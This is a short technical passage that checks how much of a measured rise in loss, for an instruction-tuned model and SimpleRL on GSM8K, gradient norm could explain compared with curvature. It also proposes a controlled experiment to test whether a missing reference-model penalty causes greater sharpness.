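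Measuring the gradient norm would show how much of the rise in loss slope could explain. A model of this design has about 340 tensors, so with the study's limit of 0.001 per tensor, slope can raise the loss by at most $0.018\|g\|$. Slope alone could explain the instruction-tuned model's rise of 0.0615 on GSM8K if its gradient norm were about 3.3, but SimpleRL's rise of 0.912 would require a norm of about 50. If SimpleRL's measured norm were far below 50, most of its rise would have to come from curvature.

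Liu and colleagues suggest that some models were sharper because they lacked a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This is plausible, but the training recipes also differ in other ways, and the study did not vary the penalty alone. A direct test would train the same base model with and without the penalty, using several random seeds. It would measure sharpness at several radii before and after training, on both the reference solutions and text that each model generated.
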